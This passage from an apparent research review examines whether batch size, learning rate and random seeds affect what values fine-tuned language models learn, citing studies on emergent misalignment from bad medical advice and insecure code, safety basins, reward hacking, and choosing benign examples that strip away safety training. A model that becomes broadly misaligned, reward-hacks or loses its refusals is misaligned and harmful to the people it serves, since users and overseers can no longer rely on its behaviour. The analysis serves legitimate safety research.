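The finding may not carry over to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. In the same study, Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference model with the current one, which they interpret as a way of finding flatter solutions. This greatly improved reinforcement learning in most cases but made little difference to DPO. They also warn that a reward might have a flat but wrong peak, in which case a preference for flatness could cause reward hacking, though they did not observe this in their experiments.

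### When the flatter solution is more harmful

Supervised fine-tuning has produced a flat but undesirable solution. Soligo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared two solutions that both give bad medical advice. The narrow one behaves normally on other topics, while the broad one behaves harmfully in general.

Soligo and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice learned the broad solution without any encouragement. It gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice on other topics did not produce a useful narrow solution. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When they diluted the bad advice enough to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

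Adding a penalty to the loss produced the narrow solution. The penalty measured the KL divergence between the model in training and the original chat model on questions from other domains, which discouraged any change in behaviour there. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

Soligo and colleagues trained both solutions in three ways: as a single vector added to the model's activations, as a rank-1 LoRA and as a rank-32 LoRA. They then made three comparisons, all using the loss on the bad medical advice.

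- **Size.** They scaled each solution up and down to find the size with the lowest loss. Even at its best size, the narrow solution had a higher loss than the broad one, and it usually had to be larger.
- **Noise.** They replaced the trained weights x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random and perpendicular to x. At every value of ε, the narrow solution's loss rose more.
- **Removing the penalty.** They continued training the narrow solution without the KL penalty. Both the vector and the LoRA versions became broadly misaligned again.

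The broad solution was therefore both flatter, as measured by the noise test, and more harmful. If gradient noise favours flat solutions, it may favour whichever broad rule explains the training data, good or bad. More noise could then make a model more consistently honest after training on good preference pairs, and more generally harmful after training on bad ones.

However, the broad solution also had a lower loss, so noise isn't needed to explain why fine-tuning finds it. Lower loss could also explain the return to broad misalignment, because once the penalty was gone, the model could reduce its loss by becoming broader. Zhang and colleagues' schedule experiments fit this explanation too, since none of their 29 learning-rate schedules combined a similar or lower training loss with better broad alignment.

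The broad model may have a lower loss because the narrow model has to recognise when its rule applies. Suppose the broad model gives each bad answer in the training data a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives 60% when it recognises a medical question but 0.1% when it doesn't. If it fails to recognise 5% of the questions, its average loss is 0.83, even though it does better on the other 95%. But language models are usually good at recognising medical questions, so failures this common seem unlikely.

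The noise test also differs from gradient noise, which does not necessarily scale with the size of the solution. If y has the same length as x, as the formula suggests, the disturbance in the test is proportional to that size. The broad solution, which could achieve its lowest loss at a smaller size, would then get a smaller disturbance for the same ε. It might not look flatter if both solutions received noise of the same absolute size.

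It's also unclear how broad the "broad" solution is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmful data and found that their answers became less harmful as questions became less similar to the training data. They measured similarity using the models' activations before this fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73.

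The format of the data also affected misalignment, which fell by an average of 52.5% when Li and colleagues rewrote advice datasets as code, or code datasets as advice, while keeping the content. In one model, removing the internal direction associated with insecure-code misalignment increased the misalignment caused by bad medical advice. Different datasets therefore seem to lead to different harmful solutions, and we may learn little about the others from the flatness of one.

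*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to response length. A few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. Once the lengths matched, further training could switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned. Comparing the stability of two solutions could go wrong in the same way if their training data differ in length or format.

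## What happens to safety when batch size and learning rate are changed?

Researchers can test the effect of noise more directly than by comparing sharpness with behaviour if they train copies of a model at several batch sizes and learning rates, then count how often each copy complies with harmful requests. Several groups have done this, but with supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. They usually start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on harmless data, so nothing in the data encourages the model to stop refusing.

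Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful answers to 31.8% of their harmful requests after one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage to safety worse.

### Fewer harmful answers with gentler settings

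Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 everyday instructions with human-written answers, using batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256 and learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005. With ordinary settings, the model complied with 83 of 520 harmful requests (15.96%). With the best settings they found, it complied with 24 (4.62%), and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

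The same pattern appeared on Alpaca, where tuning the settings cut compliance from 18.46% to 8.08%, though the MT-Bench score fell slightly. Kim and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, a crude measure, but a language model acting as judge also rated the tuned models safer.

The gentler settings got extra passes over the data so that every model would learn the task about equally well, but the amount of training still differed. Five passes over Dolly at batch size 256 take about 280 updates, while one pass at batch size 16 takes 900. At the same learning rate, the large-batch run therefore has less noise, and its learning rate summed over all updates is also less than a third of the small-batch run's.

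In a separate sweep of gradient accumulation from 1 to 20 steps, models also gave fewer harmful answers at higher values. Kim and colleagues treat accumulation as a separate setting, but it is just another way to enlarge the batch. Both sweeps therefore vary batch size, so their agreement is closer to a repeat of one experiment than to independent evidence.

The learning-rate results are harder to explain by the amount of training alone. At a learning rate of 0.00005, compliance rose early and stayed high however many passes followed. At a lower rate, compliance apparently fell with further passes, from 15.56% to 8.56%, while ordinary answers stayed as good or got better. Perhaps a high learning rate does early damage that later training doesn't repair. But the paper doesn't report how much results vary between random seeds, so it's hard to know how reliable these smaller differences are.

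The data mattered even more than the settings. After training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, the model complied with none of the 520 requests. Any effect of noise on safety seems to depend heavily on what the model is learning.

### What did weight averaging change?

Kim and colleagues reduced compliance further, to 2.70%, by averaging the model's weights during training. After each update, their formula sets

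new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × current weights

They intended this to preserve some of the original model, including its safety training. But with m = 0.25, each update cuts the original weights' share of the average to a quarter of its previous value, leaving less than one millionth after ten updates. The formula then mostly averages the weights from the last few updates, so the result should behave almost like the final model. Their code may have differed from the formula, for example by mixing the average back into the model during training.

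Averaging recent weights would mainly remove noise, while pulling the model back towards its starting point would also undo some of what it had learned. Without knowing which happened, we can't credit the improvement to lower noise.

A simpler experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues mixed a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model. An equal mixture apparently brought compliance below 3%, with little effect on ordinary answers. Mixing after training can't change the noise during training, so the improvement must come from moving the weights back towards the original model.

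### A peak at middling batch sizes

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that the smallest batches did not do the most damage, although they should have if noise were the main cause of harm. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless Dolly examples, normally for five passes, and varied the batch size. A language model rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful).

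| Batch size | Updates in five passes | Noise level (η/B) relative to batch size 20 | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 10 | Below the peak |
| 5 | 100 | 4 | Below the peak |
| 10 | 50 | 2 | Around the peak |
| 20 | 25 | 1 | Around the peak |
| 40 | 15 | ½ | Below the peak |

If harmfulness simply rose with gradient noise, it should fall steadily down the table. The same is true if more training does more damage, because the number of updates also falls. A peak requires at least two opposing effects. For example, at batch size 40 the model might take too few steps to lose its safety training, while at batch size 2 it might overfit so badly that its harmful answers become less useful. Guan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

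Their 100 examples were also far from typical. They chose examples partly by squared gradient length, favouring those that would move the weights a lot. They also favoured longer answers, because selecting by gradient length alone gave mostly answers of a few words. On the five-point harmfulness scale, the original model scored 1.18. Training on the 100 selected examples raised this to 3.71, compared with 1.21 for 100 random Dolly examples and 1.61 for the whole dataset.

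Examples with unusually long gradients contribute a large share of the gradient variance in an ordinary dataset. The selected examples also differ from the others in content and may push the weights in a more harmful direction, so this result does not establish that high variance causes harm.

In a more realistic test, Guan and colleagues trained for one pass on a 2,000-example dataset in which 1% were their selected examples. Harmfulness was substantially greater with smaller batches, as a noise account predicts, but here, too, smaller batches meant more updates.

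Learning rate had a clearer effect. In training on the selected examples alone, harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above about 0.00005. The paper suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution.

### The safety basin

The usual explanation for these results is that safe behaviour survives only in a limited region around the original weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, call this region the safety basin. They moved the weights of four chat models by increasing distances in random directions. The models kept refusing harmful requests up to a certain distance, beyond which their safety collapsed almost at once. Their general abilities declined more gradually.

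Fine-tuning can move a model out of this basin. Kim and colleagues suggest that small batches and high learning rates make this more likely, and they found that models whose weights had moved further tended to comply more often. When they added Gaussian noise to the weights, safety had disappeared by a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, though ordinary answers were still fairly good.

Scatter alone can change average behaviour, for example when a model is safe only within a basin. Suppose a model stays safe as long as noise moves it less than 1 unit in either direction along some line. Doubling the noise's standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the share of runs that end up outside the basin from about 0.1% to almost 10%.

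Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, add that the basin is much wider in some directions than in others. They define the alignment direction as the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the base model it came from. They then compared how far they could move the weights along this direction and along a direction learned from harmful examples before safety broke down:

| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
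|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, so Yang and colleagues penalized all perpendicular movement during fine-tuning. On a dataset with 10% harmful examples, this cut harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without reducing accuracy on the intended task. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead didn't help.

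In a space with billions of dimensions, a random step is also almost perpendicular to any given direction. Peng and colleagues took such random steps, and safety stayed intact over a considerable distance. The harmful direction must therefore be dangerous for some reason beyond being perpendicular, and gradient noise need not do harm just because it is nearly perpendicular too.

The penalty experiment has a related weakness. Almost every direction is perpendicular to the alignment direction, so a penalty on perpendicular movement restricts nearly all movement and may work mainly by keeping the model close to where it started. The penalty also made little difference on entirely harmless data, reducing harmful answers from 2.4% to 1.6%.

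### Is gradient noise large enough to leave the basin?

A rough calculation suggests that random movement alone usually isn't enough. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight. Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate, so if noise dominates, 900 updates at a learning rate of 0.00002 (one pass over Dolly at batch size 16) would make each weight drift by about

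0.00002 × √900 = 0.0006

Noise alone would move a weight by a fifth of what the Qwen model tolerated, which was about 0.003. If every update pushed the weight the same way, it would move by 0.018, six times the tolerated amount. A consistent push is therefore much more likely than noise to move the model past that limit. Noise alone could reach the limit under harsher settings, such as five passes at a learning rate of 0.00005, which would give a drift of about 0.0034.

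Guan and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the direction of the weight changes matters. At their usual settings, 25 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005 could move each weight by only about 0.00125, assuming an optimizer like Adam. This is less than a third of the 0.004 at which Gaussian noise destroyed safety in Kim and colleagues' test, yet training on the selected examples still broke safety. Training on random examples, with the same number of updates and the same learning rate, did almost no damage.

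An important limitation of the calculation is that Gaussian noise disturbs every weight independently, while gradient noise moves many weights together in directions that matter for the training examples. Gradient noise could therefore do more harm over the same distance, especially if some of those examples push the weights in a harmful direction.

Safety can also fail when the training data doesn't strongly oppose it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely damaged safety in models that had previously refused every harmful request. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted less with safety reduced harmful compliance in one model from 83.0% to 54.2%, but didn't prevent the damage. This shows that directed training can cause broad damage, but not that random noise would do the same.

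Small random changes to a model's weights can make it more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick it into complying. Peng and colleagues tested jailbreaks designed for particular models and found that many failed after such changes, probably because the attackers had fitted the prompts closely to the original weights. The same small amount of noise can leave ordinary refusals unchanged.

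### Losing an old behaviour or learning a new value

These experiments mainly measure forgetting: how much of a model's learned refusal of harmful requests survives training on something else. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) explicitly treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. The honesty and politeness example instead concerns which value a model learns when new training data support both equally well.

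Guan and colleagues provide a useful test of the difference. They first made a model harmful with their 100 selected examples, then trained it on 2,000 ordinary clinical questions and answers. This time, a higher learning rate left the model safer:

| Learning rate in the second stage | Harmfulness after the second stage |
|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 3.39 |
| 0.000008 | 3.20 |
| 0.00002 | 2.78 |

Training on the clinical data alone gave a score of 1.31, so the harmful behaviour was fading but had not disappeared. Harmfulness fell as the learning rate rose, which suggests that a higher rate erases more of whatever the model learned before, good or bad, rather than favouring harmful values. The fall was more gradual when the second stage used ordinary Dolly examples instead of clinical ones, perhaps because the Dolly data resembled the examples that had caused the harmful behaviour.

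Kim and colleagues' wider tests fit the same explanation. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly with their best settings across three models. In each pair of figures below, the ordinary result comes first.

| Model | Compliance with harmful requests | Score on harmless prompts | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 16.0% → 4.6% | 80.5 → 74.8 | 32.6 → 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 63.5% → 13.3% | 88.6 → 80.0 | 32.5 → 42.6 |
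| Phi-3, 3 billion | 49.0% → 18.3% | 82.9 → 77.6 | 37.3 → 40.6 |

The harmless prompts came from a collection of jailbreaks and similar-looking innocent requests. All three tuned models did worse on these harmless prompts, which suggests that the better settings preserved a general tendency to refuse as well as good judgement about when to refuse. A model should be able to learn stronger values about preventing harm without becoming less helpful with innocent requests.

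TruthfulQA comes closer to measuring honesty. It asks questions that often attract false but popular answers, and all three tuned models answered more truthfully. However, the paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so the tuned models may just have kept more of the truthfulness they already had.

Forgetting could still matter in preference training. A model usually starts with values from supervised fine-tuning, and aggressive settings might weaken any that the preference pairs don't reinforce. If an honest model is trained on pairs that reward only politeness, a high learning rate could make it less honest even if gradient noise doesn't affect which value it learns from the pairs.

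### Sweeps within preference training

A brief search found no sweep of batch size in preference training that measured safety, honesty or stated values on unfamiliar prompts. The search focused on DPO, so it may have missed relevant experiments with reward models or reinforcement learning, as well as results in developers' published reports on their models.

The closest match is Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues' large study of learning rate and β, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on about 259,000 preference pairs, in one pass of roughly 2,000 updates. They kept the batch size at 128 and tried learning rates from 0.00000008 to 0.000008, though not every rate for every model. They tested the trained models on four measures of conversational quality and seven other benchmarks covering subjects such as science,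 mathematics and truthfulness.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination of settings would beat the worst in about 84.5% of conversations, and the worst combinations left the model worse than it started. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 0.0000004 gave the best conversations, while a rate ten times as high gave the best average on the other benchmarks. The learning rate can therefore change the balance between behaviours outside the training data, even when the preference pairs stay the same.

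Loss on held-out preference pairs predicted performance on the benchmarks poorly, with rank correlations between 0.10 and 0.18 across all the Qwen3 models. This suggests underspecification is a practical problem for DPO too.

The study cannot show that noise caused the differences, because raising the learning rate increased both noise and the total amount of training, and each combination of settings had only one random seed. The best settings also depended on the data. The highest learning rate that Mahadik and colleagues tried on UltraFeedback gave the best overall score at every model size. They published the benchmark scores for every setting, including TruthfulQA, so checking how truthfulness changed with the learning rate would take little work.

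Smaller DPO sweeps are less informative about values. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains variants of DPO at three learning rates and for two training lengths, and compares how often their answers win. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that learning rate has little effect on how well models recognize paraphrases.

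If preference training uses much lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning, the weights should also move less at random. At 0.000004, the highest rate that all the Qwen3 models shared, each weight would drift by less than 0.0002 over 2,000 updates, under a tenth of what the Qwen2.5 model tolerated. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to push a DPO run out of the safety basin, though it could still influence which value the model learns within the basin.

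A batch-size sweep on a common preference dataset could also miss an effect on values because the model learns very little about them from the pairs. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that common preference datasets barely change the values models express, because the preferred and rejected responses tend to express similar ones. With pairs constructed to have a wider gap in values, preference training could override what the model had learned during supervised fine-tuning, and the result depended on the training algorithm.

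## Is the cause noise, or how far training went?

Higher learning rates and smaller batches usually train the model further as well as adding noise. Perhaps the extra training changes the model's behaviour, and noise has little to do with it. If so, a model fine-tuned on insecure code becomes broadly harmful because it has learned more from the code, and a run with less noise would become just as harmful if it continued for long enough.

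### Misalignment after the task is learned

The best evidence for this explanation comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They trained the open models with LoRA for one pass over 5,400 examples, or about 43 updates at batch size 128. Copies trained on secure code served as controls. All the models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned).

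Only 2 of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, scored significantly below their controls with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed. These results may exaggerate the role of chance, because a small difference can decide whether a gap counts as significant. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gaps were 0.99 and 2.06 points, and the smaller one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

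Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models during training. For each run that became misaligned, they found the last checkpoint without a significant gap and measured how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then:

| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint without a significant gap (of 40 updates) | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100.0% |
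| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided a statistically significant gap while keeping at least 90% of the task. But the test can miss a real gap, and choosing the latest checkpoint that passes favours those that passed by chance. Early stopping may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Under system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the control's 21–27%.

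Later updates therefore changed the models' behaviour while adding little to their performance on the task. This fits the idea that too much training causes misalignment, but later updates also add noise. If the learning rate is constant and the errors are independent, 40 updates accumulate five times as much noise variance as 8. The controls are more informative because they trained for as long, with the same batch size and probably similar noise. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though it could still amplify the effect of training on insecure code.

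OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 0.03 of the default instead. The misalignment gap between the insecure-code model and its control shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. However, over the same number of updates, the lower rate makes both the steady movement of the weights and their random drift from gradient noise about 33 times smaller, so the result can't show which reduction mattered.

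Misalignment can appear well before training loss stops falling. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, typically after only about 39% of the eventual drop in loss. Stopping early could not both prevent this and keep 90% of that drop. But the test questions, like the medical advice, concerned safety and harm, so they may partly have measured what the data taught directly. Truthfulness declined in only 7 of the 12 models, and usually much later.

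Continued training can also undo a safeguard. During supervised fine-tuning, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrains internal features linked to emergent misalignment. This worked well for one pass over the data, but misalignment returned when training continued for several more.

### Comparing runs at the same training loss

Comparing runs at the same loss can separate the effect of a setting from the effect of learning more. Suppose a model trained with more noise ends with a loss of 0.9 and chooses honesty 60% of the time, while one trained with less noise ends with a loss of 1.1 and chooses honesty 70% of the time. If the noisier run's rate was also 70% when its loss was 1.1, the extra training is enough to explain the difference. If the rate had already fallen to 60% by then, something other than the loss must explain it.

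Comparing runs at the same loss requires checkpoints from throughout each run and more than one test of behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through supervised fine-tuning and found that hallucinations rose early in medical training. Two runs at the same loss could therefore match on one behaviour and differ on another.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and looked for differences at matched loss. Their 29 learning-rate schedules lasted about 300 updates and followed a cosine curve, with or without restarts, or triangular cycles.

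Their main measure was the Max Score Difference. They considered every pair of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and took the largest gap in score. A large gap could mean that some schedule had found a different, better-aligned solution. Zhang and colleagues scored alignment from 0 to 100 and calculated the measure for different numbers of questions:

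| Type of question | Number of questions | Max Score Difference | Correlation between loss and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 24 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| Harmfulness | 50 | 9.1 | 0.35 |
| Harmfulness | 100 | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| Harmfulness | 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| General | 24 | 9.9 | 0.42 |
| General | 50 | 7.0 | 0.30 |
| General | 100 | 5.2 | 0.52 |
| General | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |

The 29 runs form 406 pairs, so the largest gap is likely to involve one score that is too high by chance and one that is too low. More questions make each score more precise, so most of the apparent advantage of some schedules was probably measurement error.

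Misalignment followed the training loss more closely on some sets of questions than on others. Loss accounted for about 71% of the variation in misalignment between runs on the largest harmfulness test, but only about 26% on the largest general test (both figures are squared correlations). Measurement error, chance during training and the schedules themselves could all have contributed to the rest.

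The experiment is also a weak test of the effect of noise. If errors from separate updates add up, their total variance depends on the sum of the squared learning rates. Compared with a constant rate that has the same total over the same number of updates, a cosine decay to zero gives 1.5 times the variance, and equal triangular cycles starting from zero give 1.33 times. The two schedules therefore differ in variance by only about 13%. Raising the batch size from 8 to 128, with the same learning rate and number of updates, would cut the variance by a factor of 16.

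The loss curves also support Zhang and colleagues' caveat that the runs may all have reached the same minimum. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate produced very similar curves, and the cosine curves eventually converged. Other solutions exist for this kind of data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports a narrower one, reached by adding a KL penalty, though its loss was higher.

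Together, the two studies suggest that the amount of training could plausibly be the cause instead of noise, but they don't rule out an effect of noise. Neither study varied batch size on its own or trained on preference pairs, and both used LoRA.

### Equal loss can hide different distances

Two models can have the same training loss after moving different distances. In the honesty and politeness example, the loss depends only on h + p, so a model with h = 2 and p = 2 has the same loss as one with h = 6 and p = −2. If both started at zero, the first has moved 2.8 units and the second 6.3. The first chooses the blunt, honest answer half the time, and the second almost always does.

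The same problem occurs in real DPO runs. The DPO loss depends on β times the change in the model's log-probabilities, so a run with twice the β needs only half the change to reach the same loss. For small changes, the KL divergence from the reference model grows roughly with the square of the change, so doubling β should cut the divergence at the same loss to about a quarter.

On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov found that two DPO runs had validation losses that agreed to the third decimal place, but KL divergences that differed by a factor of 3.3 to 3.9. On another preference dataset, HelpSteer3, the ratio reached about 10 by the sixth pass, though with only one random seed. A matched-loss comparison of DPO runs should therefore keep β fixed. Even then, one run might make the preferred response more likely while another reaches the same margin by making both responses less likely.

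In supervised fine-tuning, the learning rate affects how far a model moves by the time it reaches a given loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trained four 1-billion-parameter models on only the preferred responses from a preference dataset. At the same training loss, models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Their internal representations had also moved further from those of the original model.

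This is good evidence that training settings can affect behaviour at matched loss, although the tests measured abilities instead of values. On a second dataset, the models forgot quickly at first, and their scores then stayed fairly stable as the loss fell.

Rofin and colleagues explain the effect without relying on noise. Within a single update, the representations moved roughly in proportion to the size of the step, while each further increase in step size reduced the loss by less. If a step of size a moves the representations by a and lowers the loss by a − a²/2, then steps of 0.2 move them about 1.1 units for each unit of loss removed, while steps of 1 move them 2 units. Training with longer steps therefore moves the model further to reach the same loss.

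Most of this movement came early in training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) offers a possible reason. It proves that the forgetting in one step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss. A batch with a loss of 4 therefore allows twice as much forgetting as one with a loss of 1. This is only an upper limit, but it applies whether or not the gradient is noisy.

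Noise could still explain part of why long steps are less efficient. For a short step of plain SGD, the loss falls on average by about

η‖G‖² − (η²/2) [ GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B ]

where G is the true gradient, H is the Hessian and Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The first term in the square brackets is the cost of overshooting, which exists even with the full gradient. The second is the cost of noise, and it shrinks as the batch size B grows. Rofin and colleagues kept the batch size at 256, so their results can't show how much each cost mattered.

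*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), a newer study of supervised training, hints that overshooting matters more than noise. It compared runs that had learned a new task about equally well. In one comparison, the run with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on tests of earlier abilities. The study's main tests also cover refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks.

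If the learning rate and batch size fall by the same factor over a fixed number of passes, the total harm from noise in plain SGD stays about the same, while the harm from overshooting falls. Less forgetting would then suggest that overshooting was the cause. This reasoning is less reliable for AdamW. Also, if the learning rate fell by a larger factor than the batch size, the noise level fell too.

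### Would matching the distance settle it?

Researchers could compare runs that reached the same loss and moved equally far from the starting model, but the result would depend on how they measured distance. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a small image classifier in several ways and tried to predict how much it forgot. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

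Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, which learns from pairs of correct and incorrect answers, much as DPO does. On science questions, it caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Both methods also moved the model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning did for the same task performance. If KL divergence from the starting model completely determined forgetting, gradient noise could affect forgetting only by changing that divergence.

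Other results make such a simple rule unlikely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across supervised and reinforcement-learning runs, which leaves about 73% of the variation unexplained. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) finds that more divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another, though it had only six data points for each combination of model and task.

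The starting model matters too. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared two versions of a Mistral model, each trained with a different kind of reinforcement learning, across 48 supervised fine-tuning settings. One version stayed safer than the other even when fine-tuning had changed the model's outputs only slightly.

Matching the distance could also hide a real effect of noise. Suppose noise makes a model less honest by pushing it further from its starting point. If researchers compared only high-noise and low-noise runs with the same KL divergence, they would remove that difference in distance and might wrongly conclude that noise had no effect. Matching only the loss keeps the difference, but it can make the effect of longer steps look like an effect of noise.

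## How much does the random seed alone change what is learned?

Two runs that differ only in their random seed have the same data, settings and number of updates, so any difference between them must come from chance, not from the noise level or the amount of training. If such runs learn different rules, the preference pairs must not have determined which rule was learned. The spread between runs then indicates how much randomness can change the outcome.

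Gradient noise is only part of the randomness that the seed controls. The seed determines the order of the training pairs, any dropout, and any responses the model samples during reinforcement learning. It also sets the starting values of new weights, such as a reward model's output layer or LoRA matrices. If DPO updates all the weights of an existing model and uses no dropout, the seed controls only the batches. Otherwise, the variation between seeds may overstate the effect of gradient noise.

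### Twenty-five reward models from the same preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that preference data underspecify reward models, so models that do equally well on familiar pairs can disagree about unfamiliar responses. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, each with its own seed, then trained each copy five times on the same preference pairs, changing only the fine-tuning seed. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes. The tasks included judging summaries of Reddit posts and judging the helpfulness of answers in a dialogue.

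On held-out pairs, the 25 largest reward models picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-16 selection, in which a language model writes 16 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Two reward models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time. The trained ones agreed this often:

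| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time. Changing only the fine-tuning seed had a smaller effect, which limits how much noise during preference training can explain. Much of the variation arose before preference training, partly because each model was pretrained on a different sample of the same collection of documents.

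The fine-tuning seed mattered relatively more in larger models, though. In the smallest models, changing it alone caused 55% as much disagreement on summaries as changing the pretraining seed did, and in the largest it caused 72% as much. For dialogue, the figure rose from 64% to 80%. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and today's models are far larger than any of these.

Disagreement about the best of 16 responses can also overstate how much reward models differ, because several responses may be nearly tied. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 16 summaries, its picks scored 1.78 points higher on average than random summaries, by its own scoring. The gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by those with different pretraining seeds. Reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning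 seed therefore mostly gave the chosen summaries high scores, even when they scored another summary higher.

Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write summaries. As training went on, the reward models' rankings of its responses diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. This makes sense because training favours responses that the reward model it uses overrates, and the other reward models don't share all of its errors.

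Reward models trained with different seeds do share some biases. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After reinforcement learning, the proportion rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models, and also when all five were averaged. The seed seems to have affected how much more common lists became, but something common to several runs favored them. Gradient noise could have contributed, but comparing seeds can't show whether it did, because every run had a similar noise level.

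### Ten reward heads on one frozen model

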